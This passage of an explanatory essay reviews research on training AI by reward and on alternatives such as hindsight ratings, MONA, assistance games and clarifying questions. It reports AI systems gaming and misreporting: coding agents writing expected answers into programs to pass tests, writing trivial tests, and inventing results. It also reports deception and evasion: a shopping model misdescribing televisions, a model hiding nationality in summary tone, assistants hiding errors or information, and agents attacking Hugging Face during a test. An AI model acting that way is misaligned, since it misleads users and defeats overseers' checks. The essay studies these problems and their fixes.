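The higher ratings suggest that using ratings as a reward is risky, but the study doesn't show that training on ratings caused the conversations. People who want a chatbot to agree with them may start such conversations more often and be pleased when it agrees. The increase over time could also come from a change in who uses the chatbot or what they ask it. And a conversation that could distort someone's judgement may not have done so.

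### Where outcome feedback has worked

Training on outcomes does the least harm when the answer can be checked and is most of what people want. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the models rewarded for correct answers became more accurate. The chart-reading models also became more accurate once their reward depended on the answer. In both cases the researchers changed the reward themselves, so the improvement is as well established as the damage from the poorer rewards.

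Outcome feedback can greatly improve a model's performance in mathematics, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain depends on the feedback being accurate. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly three quarters as much as accurate ones did, so only about eight points of its gain clearly depended on accuracy. Random rewards didn't help some other model families, which would presumably need accurate ones to improve.

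In Thaman's tasks, the models trained mainly by reward took more shortcuts, but they often did more of the work correctly too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero succeeded in 81.2 percent of cases, compared with 77.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3, and o3 succeeded in 87.9 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4o. A grader that the agents couldn't access checked the results against hidden data, so invented results didn't count as successes, though copied answers could. These are the same loose comparisons as before, so they don't prove that reward caused the improvement.

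In METR's review, maintainers would have accepted about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, after the adjustment for strictness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on the earlier Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests didn't measure. So newer models can get better at things a test leaves out, perhaps because of other parts of their training.

Cheating is also far from universal. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit most of the tests. On the 145 problems with clear instructions and fair tests, the agents wrote the expected answers directly into their programs 0, 0.7 and 2.1 percent of the time. The other nine problems had faulty tests, which might reject a correct answer because it wasn't the one the test expected. On these, the agents wrote in the expected answers two,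 three and four times.

Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference fits Zhong and colleagues' finding, from their impossible tasks, that an agent is more likely to cheat when it can't pass the test by following the instructions. Gabor and colleagues didn't compare ways of training, so neither the low rates on fair problems nor the high rates on faulty ones show whether training on outcomes leads to cheating.

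Better tests and tighter limits on file access also reduce cheating. When Thaman made the checks stricter and kept the agents away from files they didn't need, the average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests completely nearly ended the cheating, but it also made the models worse at the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating.

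Some newer models seem to behave better. Gabor and colleagues found that cheating had declined among Anthropic's reasoning models, though not clearly across all the companies whose models they tested. In Thaman's standard tasks, two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, took no shortcuts. Anthropic trained both partly by reward, so training by reward doesn't inevitably leave a model with the habit of taking shortcuts.

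Gabor and colleagues gave every model the same set of problems, so they warn that cheating may only have moved to harder ones. Thaman's results suggest they could be right. When the honest solution took more work and the shortcuts stayed the same, the cheating rate rose in all 13 models, including from 0 to 1.8 percent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0 to 1.2 percent in Claude Opus 4.5. Neither of those two increases is large enough to rule out chance, but all 13 rates would be very unlikely to move in the same direction by chance.

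## Feedback and designs that take the person into account

Stricter tests and tighter limits on file access make shortcuts harder, but they give a system no information about why someone wanted the work done. Researchers have tried to provide some of that information by changing when people judge the work, what they judge, and what the reward depends on.

### Ratings after the consequences

A shopper who asks a chatbot to help her find an 8K television can rate its advice when the chat ends or after the television arrives. The early rating depends partly on what she expects of the television, so the chatbot can get a better rating by raising her expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on later ratings would prevent this.

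The researchers simulated the consequences of advice, because collecting training data by letting people act on bad advice would be slow and sometimes harmful. A small language model played a shop assistant who could see the features of three products. A larger one played a customer, who had to ask about the products before choosing one or none. In ordinary training, the simulated customer compared conversations straight away, while in hindsight training it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

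An immediate rating depends on the perceived state *p*, which the assistant's words can change. The simulated outcome stands in for the actual state *w*. The simulation doesn't take the assistant's words into account, so even if it is inaccurate, praising a television can't improve its simulated picture.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained models. Each person received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the advice. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement and could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

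| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored more if its price was close to that of the cheapest suitable product. The immediate ratings were almost the same for both models, so a shop with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. In one example, the model trained on immediate ratings wrongly described two televisions as having 8K resolution.

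The participants were real, but the ratings used in training came from a language model. The participants also shopped for a product to meet a requirement the researchers had given them. A real buyer might find that she can't see the difference 8K makes, or that the screen is too big for her room. People can learn what they want from experience, but a simulation that starts from a fixed requirement leaves this out.

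Hindsight also helps only if the person looking back learns the relevant fact. A tenant who has missed three meetings because the lobby clock is slow will still blame herself if nobody tells her it is slow.

### Approval before the consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, took nearly the opposite approach and kept the consequences out of the feedback. They were concerned about plans in which an early step makes a later measurement easier to pass. Ordinary training by reward gives the early step credit for everything that follows. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", scores step *i* by

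*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward and *A*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

Suppose the program in Brontosaurus Tower redesigns the complaints form in January and, starting in February, earns money for every missing complaint. Ordinary training rewards the program for hiding the form, because fewer complaints arrive in the months that follow. Under MONA, a building manager scores the proposed redesign in January. She probably gives hiding the form a low score, and the lack of complaints in February doesn't raise it.

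One of the experiments has the same structure. A language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better programs.

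Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times and gave both the same scores for each step. The improvement therefore came from not crediting the first step with the second step's score. But the set-up was artificial, because they had to prompt a competent model to program badly so that it had something to learn.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. In the same task, a model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system can still gain by making a bad plan sound good to the overseer.

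They also warn against basing approval on outcomes. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. When approval came from scoring the decision that a fixed copy of the model made, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines how far approval can depend on outcomes before the protection disappears.

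Whether to judge a plan before or after its consequences depends on where the deception is likely to be. If a program argues persuasively for cheap motors, the manager may approve them, and only the tenants who use the lifts will find out that the motors break down. If the program plans to hide the complaint form, anyone who reads the plan will object, but the later complaint count will look excellent. A landlord might want both judgements, but once he adds the later one to the reward for the plan, the program can again be rewarded for early steps that corrupt that judgement.

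### A goal that only the person knows

Both methods still reward the system for somebody's verdict. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different arrangement in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward,

*R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ₐ; *d*),

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ₕ and *a*ₐ are their actions, and *d* is what the person wants. Only the person knows *d*. The assistant has to infer it from what she does, and the best strategies for the pair are those with the highest expected total reward. In games that Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved by computer, the simulated person chose actions that taught the robot her goal, and the robot interpreted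 them as teaching.

In such a game, a complaint is evidence about *d* and no longer sets the reward. The program would gain nothing by hiding the form, because the tenants would be just as badly off and the program would have less information.

Suppose all the tenants in the lift example want the same thing, but the program hasn't been told whether they are late for meetings or only bored. New motors cost £600,000 and are worth £1 million to late tenants and £300,000 to bored ones. Mirrors cost £8,000 and are worth £300,000 to bored tenants and nothing to late ones. The shared reward is the value minus the cost.

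| | Tenants are late | Tenants are bored |
|---|---|---|
| Install motors | £400,000 | −£300,000 |
| Hang mirrors | −£8,000 | £292,000 |

If the program assigns a 30 percent probability to the tenants being late, installing motors has an expected reward of −£90,000 and hanging mirrors has one of £202,000. If it could first find out for certain whether the tenants are late or bored, it would install motors for late tenants and hang mirrors for bored ones, for an expected reward of £324,400. A £10,000 survey that finds out which they are is therefore well worth the cost.

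More generally, let *q* be the chance that the tenants are late. Choosing mirrors for late tenants loses £408,000 compared with the right choice, and choosing motors for bored ones loses £592,000. The program should ask when

min(£408,000 × *q*, £592,000 × (1 − *q*)) > cost of asking.

With a £10,000 survey, this holds when *q* is between about 2.5 and 98.3 percent. Outside that range, *q* is close enough to 0 or 100 percent for the program to act.

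### When asking isn't worth it

If the tenants can correct a mistake, the program could hang the mirrors first and then install the motors if anyone objects. If late tenants object at once, this has an expected reward of £322,000, £7,600 more than the survey. If the delay costs late tenants more than about £25,000, the survey is better again. Trying the motors first wouldn't allow the same correction, because the program couldn't recover the £600,000.

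*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes this comparison in ordinary language. It lists guesses about what the user wants, weighs them against the conversation, and simulates how the user would answer a question if each guess were right. It asks only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify the question. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model specially trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. When users could correct its answers afterwards, it often calculated that asking would offer no benefit.

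Language models simulated the users in these tests, and they don't get tired of questions, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give a real user's time. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains assistants to follow numerical penalties stated in the prompt, so a user in a hurry can set a high penalty for questions.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tested an assistant on people. After training in how to ask questions, the assistant got closer to the intended result and used 1,420 fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per round. The saving was in the model's internal reasoning, while the text it showed people grew by 131 tokens.

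Correction suits people who find out what they want only when they see a result. A tenant may say honestly in a survey that she is bored, then realise in front of the mirrors that she minds being late. The method depends on people speaking up, though, and Ms Okoro, who hates making a fuss, may not.

### When the person model is wrong

A survey is useful only if the program interprets the answers correctly. Suppose that bored tenants and late ones both ask for faster lifts, just as the plant buyer asked for a faster report. A program that takes the answer literally will install the motors either way. Its expected reward, including the cost of the survey, is then −£100,000, compared with £202,000 for hanging mirrors without asking anybody. In this example, a wrong model of how people answer is worse than no model. A program that predicted the same answer from both groups would skip the £10,000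 survey, or ask what the tenants had missed while waiting.

The largest practical test of assistance games also depended on how well the researchers modelled people. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a person and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

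A standard reward-based training method produced an assistant that hardly helped. Early in training, its guesses were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues separated guessing from acting. Their program learned to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and used those predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

In simulation, the person needed 245 block changes when building alone and 179 with this assistant, which built about 26 percent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only about 3 percent and left the person with 241 changes. Sixteen real people then built a house with each assistant and with a human expert. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They were impressed that the new assistant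 often removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

The researchers trained assistants with eight different models of the person. Two of the models assumed that people play almost perfectly and finished at least 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 percent. The assistants trained with those two did worst. But in most pairings an assistant was still better than none, so the experiment shows that a poor model makes the help worse, not that it makes the help harmful.

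Minecraft also makes the person's goal unusually clear. The participants had a finished plan in front of them, whereas someone designing her own house may not know how high she wants the walls until she sees them. The training program had the plan too, and used it to calculate the reward. Nobody has a plan of what the tenants in Brontosaurus Tower want, so the designers would have to invent realistic tenants for the program to practise on, and any mistakes in them would carry over to how it treats real ones.

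For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one model play a user with a written task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The judge would know the task, so the assistant couldn't earn reward just by convincing the user. The assistant could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### What the assistant lets the person see

An assistant that shares the person's goal has a reason to report its failures. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterpart to Lang and colleagues' example of the assistant that learned to hide error messages. An installation works half the time. The user gains 1 point by running an experiment if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a message, running the experiment is worth −0.5 points on average, so she does better to skip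 it and get 0. With a message, she runs it only when the installation worked and gets 0.5 points on average. The assistant gets the same reward as she does, so it turns the messages on.

But Emmons and colleagues also prove that such an assistant sometimes does best by limiting what she sees. In one case, she has to choose from a list of software versions, and only the assistant can tell which are compatible with her other software. If it can't talk to her, it does best by removing the incompatible ones. This seems harmless, and if she knows that the assistant does it, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one.

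Suppose a user is choosing between two computers for a job, both built for ordinary processing. The assistant wants to know whether she would prefer one built for graphics, so it disguises one of them as a graphics machine and watches which she picks. It does this to choose better for her later, but she might reasonably object to being deceived, even for her own benefit.

These two reasons disappear if the person and the assistant can tell each other everything without spending any time or effort. Real conversation takes time and people misunderstand one another, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentives to remain in practice.

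Free conversation doesn't remove a further reason, which is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth 1 or 7 points, with equal chances, and the worse one is worth nothing. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so its average value is 4. In a common model of human error, people choose the better of two options with probability

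e^*u* / (1 + e^*u*),

where *u* is the difference in value between the two. With the summary, she gets 4 × 0.982, or about 3.93 points on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly 73 percent of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9 percent when it is 7, for an average of about 3.86. The assistant therefore withholds the manual.

The gain is tiny, and it comes entirely from an assumption about how she makes mistakes. A real user might find the manual just as easy to follow. An assistant with the wrong model of her errors would then withhold information from her without any benefit.

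### A model that helps and manipulates

A good model of the person can also make manipulation easier. Williams and Carroll's chatbots relied on recognising susceptible users, and Emmons and colleagues' assistant with the disguised computer needs a model of how the user chooses.

Rewarding the assistant for achieving the person's real goal removes much of the motive, as long as the assistant can't change that goal. Otherwise it may earn more reward by changing what the person wants, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

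Recent theory doesn't deal well with assistants that change what a person wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a person and an assistant who start without a shared language can learn to work together efficiently. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches or exceeds about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but the sequence of changes must be fixed before the game begins. The paper also proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they do when the assistant changes what the person wants.

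### Standards for the job

A good building manager wouldn't hide the complaints form even if the landlord wanted it hidden. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes holding AI systems to similar standards, rather than to the preferences of a user or developer. These would be standards that fit the system's social role and that everyone with a stake in that role agrees to. For the program in the tower, they might include keeping the form easy to find, setting the clocks correctly and never trading safety for speed.

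*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that when paid raters choose the better of two answers, they are judging how well each meets certain criteria for that kind of answer, not reporting what they want for themselves. If developers recorded the criteria along with the choice, the feedback would include part of the reason for it. The paper also points out that when ratings are collected only once, the system keeps following them after people's standards have changed.

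Role standards have an advantage when stakeholders disagree. The lift game gave all the tenants one goal and left out the landlord, but a rule against hiding the form protects tenants from the landlord without anyone having to add up their desires. Agreeing on the rules is difficult because the landlord, the tenants and the mail boy may want different ones, and the people with the least power may be left out of the discussion. Building managers can draw on a tradition, but a general-purpose assistant does parts of many jobs, so it has no single tradition to draw on.

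Standards also leave much of the problem open. Motors and mirrors are both honest ways to deal with the lifts, and a rule about good building management can't be used to tell whether the tenants are late or bored. A rater can also be wrong about whether a system met a standard, just as a shopper can be wrong about a television. Standards work better as limits on how the program solves the problem than as a substitute for finding out what the problem is.

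### Where a plain test is better

All these methods require extra resources and can fail in new ways, so they aren't always worth using. For sorting a list of names, a simple checker uses fewer resources and is more reliable than a model of the person who wants the list.

Judging the plan can also rule out good ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because an overseer wouldn't have approved of it. Training on the result alone was the right choice for Go, because the rules define winning completely and a program can't win by persuading the scorer.

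Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of January 2025 and recommended better monitoring first, except where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the advice may not suit the most capable systems now. It still makes sense for a small program with a narrow job and no way to reach its own checker.

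Tests can settle only some parts of most jobs. In the tower, an engineer can test, without asking the tenants, whether the doors ever open between floors. The engineer can also use a stopwatch to confirm that new motors deliver the speed the supplier promised, but would need to ask the tenants whether to buy the motors at all.
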